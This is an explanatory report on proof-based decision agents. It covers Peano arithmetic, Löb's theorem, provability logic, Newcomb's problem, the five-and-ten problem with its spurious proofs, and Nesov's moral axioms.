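# Consequentialist formal systems: choosing actions by proving their consequences

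## Background: theories that talk about their own proofs

A consequentialist formal system is a logical theory in which proofs about the consequences of an action settle whether that action happens. The term also covers an agent, usually a computer program, that uses such a theory to choose. The name comes from a May 2012 post by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong. He proposed that the theory itself should determine which statements to make provable, according to their effect on utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is). His proposal belongs to a line of work in decision theory that had started a few years earlier, mostly in forum posts and in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. Its contributors wanted an account of choice exact enough to write as a program, with no unexplained notion of what an agent "could" do.

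The difficulty is circularity, because the proofs are about an agent whose actions depend on which proofs exist. Ordinary intuitions about proof are a poor guide here. Some designs that look harmless behave absurdly for reasons logicians worked out decades ago, so this report covers the logic first.

### Arithmetic as a language for proofs and programs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. "PA proves S" means that there is a finite list of formulas ending in S, where each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic.

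PA directly describes only numbers. Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number, its Gödel number, and did the same for every finite list of formulas. Whether a given list is a correct proof can be checked mechanically, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check. Therefore, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a correct proof in PA of the formula with code x. The notation □S abbreviates "there is a number p such that Proof(p, code of S)". This is a statement about numbers, and it is true exactly when PA proves S.

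The same coding works for programs. Source code is text, so it has a number. A run that halts is a finite list of machine states, so it has a number too, and "program P returns 5" becomes a statement of arithmetic. If P really does return 5, then PA proves it, because the proof only has to follow the run step by step. (If P runs forever, there may be no proof of that.)

To build a formula that refers to itself, take any property C that arithmetic can express, and let D(x) be the formula "putting the number x into formula number x gives a formula with property C". Let d be the code number of D. Then D(d) is the claim that putting d into formula number d gives a formula with property C. Since formula number d is D, theResulting formula is D(d) itself. So PA proves that D(d) holds if and only if D(d) has property C. This is the diagonal lemma. Its counterpart for programs is Kleene's recursion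 theorem. A program can store a template of its own text with one gap, fill the gap with a copy of the template, and so obtain its complete source code as data. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the word "quining" for both techniques. It even treats agents as formulas of arithmetic with one gap, which the code number of the other player fills.

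### What PA proves about its own proofs

A statement of arithmetic is true if it holds of the actual numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and provable if PA has a proof of it. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivially true statement. A sound theory is consistent because ⊥ is not true, but a consistent theory can be unsound, as an example below shows. The rest of this report assumes that PA is sound.

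Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that some true sentences of arithmetic are not provable in PA. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, then □G would be true and G would be false. PA proves no falsehoods, so it does not prove G. Therefore ¬□G is true, and so is G, which is equivalent to it.

PA still proves a good deal about □. Martin Löb isolated three facts, now known as the derivability conditions:

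1. If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
2. PA proves □(S → T) → (□S → □T).
3. PA proves □S → □□S.

The first condition holds because checking a proof is a calculation, and PA proves the results of calculations. The second holds because a proof of S → T and a proof of S combine into a proof of T. The third is the first condition with its reasoning carried out inside PA. The first condition covers only sentences that PA proves. It is easily confused with S → □S, a much stronger claim that is false for Gödel's sentence G, since G is true but not provable.

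The other direction, □S → S, means that if PA proves S, then S is true. Every instance is true because PA is sound, but PA cannot prove them all. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves every sentence S that it proves equivalent to its own provability, S ↔ □S. Three years later Löb showed that it does, by proving a more general result now called **Löb's theorem**: if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S. So if PA cannot prove S, it also cannot prove that its proofs of S are trustworthy.

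The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence B equivalent to "if B is provable, then S". PA proves each line below.

1. □S → S. This is the assumption.
2. B ↔ (□B → S), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(B → (□B → S)), from the left-to-right half of line 2 by the first condition.
4. □B → □(□B → S), from line 3 by the second condition.
5. □(□B → S) → (□□B → □S), by the second condition again.
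6. □B → (□□B → □S), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → □□B, by the third condition.
8. □B → □S, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □B → S, from lines 8 and 1.
10. B, from line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
11. □B, from line 10 by the first condition.
12. S, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument first uses the assumption in line 9. The earlier lines show that, for any S, a proof of B would yield a proof of S.

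Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove ⊥. So PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. This also gives the promised example of a consistent but unsound theory, namely PA with □⊥ as an extra axiom. The theory is unsound because the extra axiom is false. It is consistent because if it led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove ¬□⊥, and it doesn't.

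Löb's theorem matters for agents because a programmer can make □S → S provable by writing the program a certain way. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs of PA, returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that the program itself returns 1, and otherwise searches forever. From the source code, PA proves "if there is a proof that this program returns 1, then it returns 1". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program returns 1, so the search finds a proof and the program returns 1. Without this argument, it would seem just as coherent for the program to search forever. The argument would also work if 1 were a bad thing to return.

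### Provability logic and the chain of worlds

Most of the arguments about such agents use only □ and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", so it is simpler to leave out the arithmetic and work in provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the second derivability condition, and a boxed form of Löb's theorem, □(□S → S) → □S. Its rules let us infer T from S and S → T, and □S from S. The third derivability condition follows as a theorem.

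Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. GL thus captures exactly the general laws of this kind that PA proves about □. Unlike PA, GL is also decidable, meaning that a program can work out in finite time whether GL proves a given formula, although the worst cases are hard (the problem is PSPACE-complete). *A primer on provability logic*, a forum post for people working on these agents, concludes from Solovay's result that nobody needs to memorise the axioms of GL, since an argument about PA that works for all sentences carries over to GL.

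For letterless sentences, which contain only ⊥, ⊤, connectives and boxes, there is a test that one can do by hand. Picture a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every world ⊥ is false and ⊤ is true, and the connectives behave as usual. The only special rule concerns the box:

- □S is true at world n if S is true at every world below n.

No world lies below world 0, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥. PA proves a letterless sentence exactly when the sentence is true at every world, and such a sentence is true of arithmetic exactly when it is true at all sufficiently high worlds.

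| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □□⊥ → □⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | true |
| 3 and above | false | false | true | true |

The sentence □⊥ is true only at world 0. At world 1 it would need ⊥ to be true at world 0, and it isn't. Since □⊥ is false at every world from 1 upwards, it is false of arithmetic, as it should be if PA is consistent. The sentence □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1. At world 1 it needs only that □⊥ be true at world 0, which it is, but at world 2 it also needs □⊥ to be true at world 1, which it isn't. So □□⊥ is false of arithmetic too. The column for ¬□⊥ illustrates the second incompleteness theorem. This sentence is true from world 1 upwards, so it is true of arithmetic, but it is false at world 0, so PA does not prove it. The last column gives an instance of □S → S that is true but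 that PA does not prove.

Each letterless sentence has the same truth value at all sufficiently high worlds. Every boxed sentence is true at world 0 and can change value only once, to false. If none of a sentence's boxed parts change between one world and the next, nothing changes after that, so a sentence with k boxes has settled by world k. The settled value matches the sentence's truth value in arithmetic because every letterless sentence is equivalent to a Boolean combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. Each of these is false in arithmetic, because PA is sound, and false from some world upwards. World n represents the case in which ⊥ behind n+1 boxes holds and ⊥ behind n boxes does not, rather than an alternative history.

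Löb's axiom is true at every world on the chain. *The Logic of Provability*, a set of MIT course notes, proves this for the more general case of branching trees of worlds. Suppose □S is false at world n. Then S is false at some world below n. Call the lowest such world m. Since S is true everywhere below m, □S is true at m while S is false there. So □S → S is false at m, and □(□S → S) is false at n. The notes also describe the logic of formulas that are true under every reading of their letters, whether or not PA proves them. This logic consists of whatever follows by ordinary inference from GL together with all instances of □S → S. The step from S to □S is no longer valid there, which is another reason to track which statements are merely true.

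Self-referential sentences fit into the same scheme. Suppose S has to satisfy an equation S ↔ F(S). Without restrictions on F, the equation may have no solution, as with S ↔ ¬S, or too many, as with S ↔ S, which every sentence solves. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, covers the case in which every occurrence of S in F(S) lies inside a box. In that case there is a formula H, not containing S, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). This solution is unique up to provable equivalence, and there are algorithms that compute it.

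The chain shows why, at least for equations with no other letters. When S occurs only inside boxes, the value of F(S) at world n depends only on the values of S at lower worlds, so the column for S can be filled in from the bottom up, with each value forced. Take S ↔ □¬S, a sentence equivalent to its own refutability. At world 0 the right-hand side is true because it is boxed, so S is true. At every later world the right-hand side requires ¬S to hold at world 0, where S is true, so S is false. This is the same column as that of □⊥, so S is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA. S is false, but PA does not refute it, because a refutation would be a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

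Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies the same procedure to Gödel's S ↔ ¬□S. S is false at world 0 and true at every later world, so the solution is ¬□⊥. For Henkin's S ↔ □S, S is true at every world, so the solution is ⊤, which agrees with Löb's theorem.

Two extensions make the theorem useful for agents. First, it works for several equations at once, so two sentences may each refer to the other's provability. Second, uniqueness also holds for sentences that aren't built from boxes. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic, however complicated, satisfy the same equation of this kind, then PA also proves them equivalent. So when a program's behaviour provably satisfies such an equation, the equation alone determines the behaviour, whatever programming language the program is written in.

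### An agent inside a deterministic world

Vladimir Slepnev set out the decision problem in the 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A program agent() returns a number A, which stands for an action. Another program, world(), calls agent() and returns a number U, the utility. Neither program takes any input or uses any randomness. The agent has the full source code of both programs as data, and quining makes it possible to include its own. The task is to write an agent() that makes U as large as possible across many different worlds, without knowing in advance which world it will be part of.

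Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first always contains 1,000 dollars. The second contains 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the player to take both. Let action 1 be taking the second box alone and action 2 taking both. Slepnev's program, in slightly different notation, is this:

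```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box1 + box2
    return box2
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same program with no input, so they return the same number. The code of world() alone is enough to prove A=1 → U=1,000,000 and A=2 → U=1,000.

A causal decision theorist would hold the prediction fixed and vary only the choice, so taking both boxes would always bring 1,000 more. But this comparison includes a payoff of 1,001,000, which no run of this program returns. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make a similar objection about two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, where causal reasoning considers combinations of moves that are logically impossible.

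For the program above, one could instead replace every call to agent() with a constant, run the result once for each action, and pick the constant with the highest payoff, as one reader of Slepnev's post suggested. This stops working when the predictor uses its own, differently written version of the agent. Then world() might contain no call to agent(), only a call to some agent2() that happens to return the same value, and someone has to prove that it does. Vladimir Nesov took up the point a month later in *Controlling Constant Programs*. He observed that control problems usually specify explicitly how the outcome depends on some variable, whereas here the agent controls a program without parameters, whose output is a single definite number from the start.

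Suppose the agent returns 2, and we want to know what U would have been if A had been 1. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since A=2, the statement A=1 → U=1,000,000 is true, but so are A=1 → U=0 and A=1 → U=12. Every conditional about the action not taken is true, so we can't use their truth to work out what that action would have led to. Requiring the conditionals to be provable doesn't help if the agent is simple enough. If its entire code is "return 2", PA proves that A is not 1, and therefore proves all of these conditionals.

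Vacuously true conditionals can mislead an agent, not just fail to inform it. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, one reader considered a world that returns 1,000 if A=1 and 5 otherwise, and an agent that gets its conditionals from an outside source. The source supplies A=1 → U=1 and A=2 → U=5, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. Both conditionals are nevertheless true, the first because the agent did not return 1. Another participant concluded that the distinction between truth and provability might be the heart of decision theory. Slepnev's own design respects that distinction, since his agent acts only on conditionals it has proved.

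## Choosing an action by searching for proofs, and how spurious proofs mislead it

### The basic agent

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* works in two stages. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length and lists every theorem of the form A=a → U=u, for any action a and any utility u. Then it picks the largest u on the list and returns the action that goes with it. A theorem of this form is a consequence statement. It gives the utility that follows from an action, and the agent uses it as a reason for taking that action. (Nesov's name for such a reason is a "moral argument".)

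In Newcomb's problem the agent soon finds the two theorems that follow from the code of world() alone, A=1 → U=1,000,000 and A=2 → U=1,000. It therefore returns 1 and gets the million.

It is less obvious why the agent doesn't also find theorems that would ruin the comparison. Since the agent returns 1, A=2 is false, so A=2 → U=5,000,000 is vacuously true. PA also proves this conditional, by following the agent's run to the result A=1. A later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, notes that such conditionals are provable as well as true in any computable universe.

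But no such proof can be short enough for the agent to find. If the agent found one, the largest number on its list would be at least 5,000,000, and it would return the action that goes with that number. The theorem's premise would then be true, so U would be at least 5,000,000, but world() never returns that much. The proof that follows the agent's run must trace the entire search, which takes far more steps than the limit allows.

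A reader of Slepnev's post wrote out the general argument. Suppose the agent returns a because A=a → U=u has the largest utility on the list. Then A=a is true and PA is sound, so the agent does get utility u. If the list had two different utilities for some other action b, the two theorems would together refute A=b, and a few more lines would prove that A=b implies any utility, including one larger than u. With that theorem on the list, the agent would have returned b. So each action the agent doesn't take comes with only one utility, except perhaps when proofs are very close to the length limit. Nesov describes this by saying that consequences appear consistent. Each action seems to lead to a possible world, although all but one of these worlds are logically impossible. Slepnev offered this as an account of what it means for a deterministic program to have been able to do something else.

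The agent can't use this argument itself to conclude that it won't return 2 and then derive nonsense about what returning 2 would bring, as another reader worried it might. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove that.

Someone else in the discussion tried to move the choice into the theory, with an axiom that says roughly this: if A=a → U=u and A=b → U=v, and u is larger than v, then A is not b. A reply pointed out that the resulting theory is contradictory, and it is easy to see how. In Newcomb's problem the axiom rules out A=2. But then A=2 → U=2,000,000 holds vacuously, so the same axiom also rules out A=1, and no action is left. In the 2010 design, therefore, the rule that turns arguments into actions stays outside the theory, in the agent's program. (Nesov's moral axioms of 2012 are a more careful attempt to bring it inside.)

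### How the proof locates the agent

This procedure doesn't specify where in the world the agent's decision matters. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* shows why that is a good thing. Besides the version of Newcomb's problem with a separately written predictor, agent2(), it considers a third version, world3(action), which receives the agent's choice as a parameter but still runs agent2() to fill the box. An agent that considers different values of the parameter while leaving everything else alone holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes. Nesov recommended substituting agent() for the parameter, ignoring where the substitution was made, and working out all the dependencies from scratch.

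The proof search identifies the predictor, so the agent's program needs no separate routine that scans the world for copies. Proving A=1 → U=1,000,000 in this world first requires the lemma that agent2() returns whatever agent() returns. Given this lemma, the assumption A=1 fixes both the prediction and the choice, and U=1,000,000 follows. But the lemma may be hard to prove, and if its shortest proof exceeds the limit, the agent will treat the prediction as something it doesn't control.

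A month later Nesov dropped the requirement that U be the output of a program. The new version starts from PA, or a stronger theory such as set theory, and adds two constants, A and U, with axioms that define them. Any definitions are allowed, as long as the agent can prove consequence statements from them. Nesov called the definition of U the agent's preference.

Textbook decision problems begin with a utility function, which assigns a utility to each action, but in Nesov's setting the agent has to discover one. He counted F as a utility function if the agent can prove F(A)=U and can also prove, for each possible action x, which number F(x) is. (The constant function that always gives U meets the first condition but not the second, since the agent doesn't know what number U is.) Any two such functions agree on the possible actions. If F and G disagreed at a possible action x, the agent could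 prove that A=x leads to two different utilities, but the consequences of a possible action have to look consistent to the agent. So the definitions of A and U determine how utility depends on the action, and deciding is mostly a matter of making that dependence explicit.

### A version without a length limit

Slepnev built his agent on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT judges an output of the agent's decision procedure by everything that follows from it, wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. It also picks a whole policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, without first updating on what the agent has observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, wrote the proof-based form of UDT in a few lines:

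```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A=a → U=u":
            return a
return the first action on the list
```

No ordinary program can carry out this procedure, because the proofs can be any length and a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. The procedure needs an oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they wanted to define the best choice rather than provide a practical algorithm.

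In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein applied the procedure to a case they call retro-blackmail. An honest researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them 150 million dollars unless the system pays 100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this. It has one chance to rewrite itself, after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides.

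The system would do best to rewrite itself so that it never pays, since the researcher would foresee this from the original code and leave the system alone. A system that follows causal decision theory declines to rewrite itself, because in its causal model nothing it does now affects what the researcher predicts from the stolen code. If the researcher predicts that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and then paying costs 100 million dollars and refusing costs 150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such a system would give up 49 million dollars to avoid being made unable to pay, if it is sure enough that the researcher's model of it won't adopt the change.

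The proof-based version of the problem omits the rewriting, which the procedure doesn't need. The outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The procedure starts with the outcome 0 and checks whether PA proves A=Pay → U=0. If it did, the procedure would return Pay, the researcher would foresee this and release the virus, and U would be −100. PA would then have proved something false, so no such proof exists. The procedure next checks A=Refuse → U=0. If the system's algorithm outputs Refuse, the researcher's prediction, which concerns the same algorithm, is also Refuse, and the researcher does nothing. PA proves this conditional, so the procedure returns Refuse and the system loses nothing.

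The same steps lead identical twins to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1 and successful exploitation 3. The agent finds no proof in PA that either action brings 3, and then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2. Soares and Fallenstein warn in a footnote that the twins' always matching is not enough to rule out a proof of "cooperating brings 3", because if PA could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove that cooperating brings 3, or any other outcome. As with Pay, there is no such proof because the agent would act on it and make it false.

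The procedure also works only if a proof exists. When the world includes chance events, an action may have no fixed utility to prove, and PA may be too weak to prove what other agents will do if they search for proofs about this agent.

### The five-and-ten problem

All these successes rely on agents that compare every consequence statement they can prove. A small change to the rule is enough to make an agent fail at a much easier task than Newcomb's problem. On a table lie a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and the agent may take one. The utility is the number of dollars, so the world's program just returns whatever the agent returns. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss an agent that takes the five if it can prove that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. In the simplest form of this agent, there is one sentence that it tries to prove:

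P: (A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0)

The agent returns 5 if PA proves P and 10 otherwise. Although one would expect P to be unprovable, since ten dollars are obviously not worth zero, PA proves each of the following.

1. □P → A=5. This is how the agent's program works.
2. A=5 → U=5. This is how the world's program works.
3. A=5 → (A=10 → U=0). If A is 5, then A=10 is false, and a false statement implies anything.
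4. A=5 → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □P → P, from lines 1 and 4.
6. P, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

So P has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

The result is consistent. The agent returns 5, U is 5, and A=10 → U=0 is true because the agent doesn't return 10. PA also proves the sensible statement A=10 → U=10, which some readers suspect the argument leaves out. From that statement and P, PA correctly concludes that A is not 10. The agent just has no instruction to use A=10 → U=10.

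A proof like that of P is spurious. It is valid, but its conclusion about the ten holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the proof is the reason the agent doesn't take it.

A shorter argument shows what has happened. If A=5, then P is true by line 4. If A=10, then U=10 and P is false. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that P is equivalent to A=5. By the agent's program, A=5 is equivalent to □P. Hence P is equivalent to its own provability, as in Henkin's question, and so PA proves it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives much the same diagnosis with a blunter example. An agent can drink a coffee or kill itself. It kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks the coffee. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. The rule in the five-and-ten problem amounts to "take the five if you can prove that you will take the five", though its wording hides this.

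A program that has to finish can't search forever for a proof of P in PA, so it gives up at some limit. Line 1 then holds only for proofs of P within the limit, and the derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof lengths. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly claim that the agent always takes the five if it searches for long enough. *AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev posted under the name Cousin it, gives an early example of the bounded case. Its program resembles the one described earlier that returns 1 once it has proved that it will, but each search has a limit. If the program finds no proof that it returns 1, it tries 2 and then 3 in the same way, and it returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev wrote out the program itself and concluded, after an involved argument, that it returns 1, which is favoured over 2 and 3 only because the program tries it first.

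More thinking time makes matters worse for the five-and-ten agent, since it fails only if it searches long enough. Experience doesn't help either. The agent never takes the ten, so it never finds out what the ten is worth. Demski and Garrabrant compare it with a person who is sure of taking the ten and wonders what would have happened with the five. The person may come up with something absurd ("I'd have to be blind!"), but the absurdity does no harm, because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent has its absurd belief about the better option. They also doubt that a bit of uncertainty would cure it. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can go through the same proof within the 95 per cent. And if the only way it could take the other bill is that a cosmic ray damages its circuits, its estimate of that action will mostly be an estimate of what happens to damaged agents.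 (Occasional random exploration is a more serious remedy, with troubles of its own.)

### A supplier of valid proofs that mislead

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted in March 2012, describes an agent whose rule looks much more reasonable than the lopsided one above. The trouble in this example comes from whoever supplies the proofs. Slepnev wrote the post because others had asked for a formal example, and he credited Benja Fallenstein with being the first to see that spurious proofs threaten UDT.

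The world returns 5 if the agent takes action 1, and 10 if it does anything else. The agent receives a proof as input and checks it. The proof must show, for some action a and utility u, that U=u if the agent takes a, and that U is at most u if it does not. If the proof is valid, the agent returns a. If the check fails, the agent solves the problem itself. This design seems cautious because the agent demands a proof that a is the best action.

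Slepnev had to get round one technical obstacle. The proof has to be about what the agent does when it receives this very proof, but no proof can contain a full copy of itself. So the input comes from a program Q, and the proof refers to Q's output instead of quoting it. Let X be this sentence:

X: if the agent, given Q's output, returns 1, then U=5; and if it returns anything else, then U is at most 5

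The program Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then outputs it. X mentions Q and Q's code contains X, which is possible through quining. Suppose X has a proof. Q finds and outputs it, the agent checks it and returns 1, and U=5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

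In the discussion of Slepnev's 2010 post, a reader imagined an outside source that misleads an agent with true but unproved conditionals. Q shows that an agent can be misled even if it insists on proofs. Wei Dai's original UDT left the mathematics to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", and Slepnev concluded that producing only valid arguments isn't enough for such a module, because they can steer the agent to arbitrary actions.

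Nobody would install Q on purpose, but Slepnev's more troubling point was that one can end up with something like it by accident. Suppose the world performs a long and complicated computation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof that action 2 is best has to work through this computation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as long as it was, because it shows that the agent won't take the other branch and so doesn't have to establish what happens there. If the designers of the proof searcher made it start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, which looks harmless, the agent may then receive the spurious proof first and act on it.

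Slepnev also described a variant in which the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the right choice, and the agent may well take it, but because of the spurious proof, which it would have accepted just as readily if the other branch had been worth 10. Someone who tested the agent only on such cases would see it choose correctly every time.

### Doubts about the argument

Readers often return to line 1 of the five-and-ten derivation, the step from "P is provable" to "the agent returns 5". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that this step relies on an ambiguity, because "P is provable" could mean either that PA proves P or that this agent's search finds a proof of P. The agent's action depends only on what its search finds.

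Suppose an agent looks for any proof comparing the two bills, stops at the first one it finds, and takes the bill that proof says is better. A proof of P may exist and still make no difference, because the agent may already have stopped at a proof that the ten is better. To establish line 1 for this agent, PA would have to show that no such rival proof comes earlier in the search. The obvious way is to prove in general that no provable statement has a shorter disproof, but PA can't prove that. If the agent instead looks only for P, line 1 can be established, but the post calls the result uninteresting. The agent's behaviour isn't so surprising when someone has built it to look for one strange sentence and take the five if it finds a proof of it.

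This criticism is right about careless retellings. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. They agree that an agent that accepts proofs in favour of either bill, and tries short proofs first, takes the ten in this simple world.

Unlike the two agents in the post, Demski and Garrabrant's own agent isn't looking for one strange sentence. It looks for any proof that taking the five leads to x and taking the ten leads to y, with x larger than y. Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. A proof in favour of the ten doesn't end the search, since the ten is only the default. If the agent finds another proof in favour of the five before it gets to P, it still takes the five. No rival proof can interfere, so line 1 holds, apart from the time limit. A sensible programmer might well write the rule "take the ten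 unless you can show that the five is better".

Slepnev's example with Q also escapes the objection. Q searches only for a proof of X, without a limit, and the agent accepts any valid proof it gets, so if X is provable, Q will find a proof and the agent will act on it. One could still complain that Q is artificial, but this complaint has less force here than against the five-and-ten agent. The example was meant to show that a proof's validity alone doesn't make it safe to act on, and one bad source of proofs is enough to show that.

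The objection does weaken the warning about accidents. Demski and Garrabrant say that replacing the world with an equivalent one that is harder to predict will make the shortest proof spurious, even for an agent that treats both bills alike. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* says more cautiously that a spurious proof becomes more likely to come first as the world gets more complicated. For such an agent, though, a spurious proof has to include a demonstration that the search won't stop at a rival before reaching it. PA can always provide one for a given stretch of the search by checking every candidate in turn, but that makes the proof enormous. Neither Slepnev nor Demski and Garrabrant work out the proof lengths that determine whether a shorter demonstration exists and whether the whole proof would still be shorter than the genuine one, so the accident is plausible, but they haven't shown that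 it must happen.

One respondent to the objection tried to defend the five-and-ten problem without defending line 1, arguing that the problem is about what an agent that ends up taking the five could have been thinking, rather than about any particular algorithm. Testing an algorithm against that question usually means first altering it so that it can go wrong. The respondent also noted that an agent may prove A=5 and do something else. For example, an agent with the chicken rule immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. These points are fair, but they don't answer the objection, and the post's author replied that the step with Löb's theorem was what needed discussing.

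### Which agents the argument catches

Spurious proofs don't mislead Slepnev's original 2010 agent, provided that its search limit is high enough. The agent finishes its search instead of stopping at the first proof, then takes the action for which it has proved the largest utility. In the five-and-ten world, A=10 → U=10 has a very short proof, so the largest utility it proves is at least 10. The agent gets the utility it has proved, which is therefore 10. A proof of the spurious A=10 → U=0 wouldn't change this, and no such proof can exist, because the agent takes the ten and the statement is false.

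A commenter under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* prefers a variant of this rule in which the agent finds, for each action a, the largest u for which A=a → U≥u is provable, then takes the action with the largest u. The commenter prefers it because PA can't prove which action such an agent will take. PA would have to prove that the agent won't find a theorem guaranteeing more utility, which means proving that some sentence has no proof. PA can't prove this of any sentence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would also prove PA's consistency.

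The protection lasts only as long as the agent can find the genuine proof within its search limit. If getting the ten depends on a computation too long for that limit, the agent may well take the five even without a spurious proof, because it has proved A=5 → U=5 and has no genuine theorem about the ten.

Another repair, proposed in the post itself, is to stop the agent from reasoning about its own choice. For each action, the agent evaluates how well a copy of itself would do if the copy took that action as soon as this particular decision came up. The copy's choice is a constant, so the self-reference that Löb's theorem exploits is gone. One commenter observed that this restores a clean boundary between the agent and everything else. That boundary is also a weakness, because a predictor such as agent2(), which is written and run separately, still predicts the original agent whatever the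 copy does. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore treats the prediction as fixed again.

The version without a length limit is also safe when an agent applies it to its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein take the argument from a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, because it proves that a leads to any outcome. The procedure considers the best outcome first, so it returns either a or another action b that PA proves leads to the best outcome. It can't return a, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. So it returns b, and since PA proves that the best outcome follows if the agent takes b, the agent gets that outcome. If PA doesn't prove of any action that the agent won't take it, no consequence statement the procedure finds can rest on such a proof.

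This reasoning works only because the agent acts on the result. Soares and Fallenstein show that the procedure can fail when it evaluates another agent's options. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to utilities 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure must find the best action for an agent whose entire program is "return Low". PA easily proves that this agent doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returned Med it would get 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action. Nothing refutes this answer, because the agent still returns Low. Slepnev warned in 2010 that his method explains only what an agent could do itself, and that an agent reasoning about another agent in the same way would "fail miserably".

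## Letting the theory decide which statements to prove: Nesov's moral axioms

In the designs so far, the agent's preferences play no part in the logical theory that supplies the proofs. A separate rule in the agent's program uses those preferences to pick an action. In a May 2012 post that he called "only a half-baked idea", Vladimir Nesov argued that this division leaves the agent open to attack. He was one of the people who had asked for the formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, in which a malicious proof searcher uses a valid proof to steer an agent to the worse action.

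Nesov concluded that if proofs can override the agent's preferences, then the preferences should be inside the theory, and the agent should just do what the theory proves. The agents in the last section choose actions even though they are deterministic programs whose actions follow from their code. In the same sense, we can talk about deciding which theorems a theory has, even though they follow from its axioms. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov had already described an agent as determining the truth of statements about itself, and through them what its environment returns. In 2012 he applied the same idea to theorems.

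A reader of Nesov's 2010 post *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* suggested another way to remove the external rule. The agent would model the world as a function world(X), where X ranges over possible agents, prove what the best of these agents would do, and then do that. But someone would have to specify which parts of the world vary with X, including any separately written predictor, and Nesov wanted this to be determined by proof.

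### The schema and Nesov's example

Let M be a theory that contains PA, definitions of A and U, and the moral axioms described below. In this section □S means that M itself proves S. (The diagonal lemma allows M's axioms to mention provability in M.) For every statement S and every utility u, M has the axiom

[(□S → U=u) and U≤u] → S

The intended reading is that if a proof of S would bring about utility u, and u is the best possible, then S holds.

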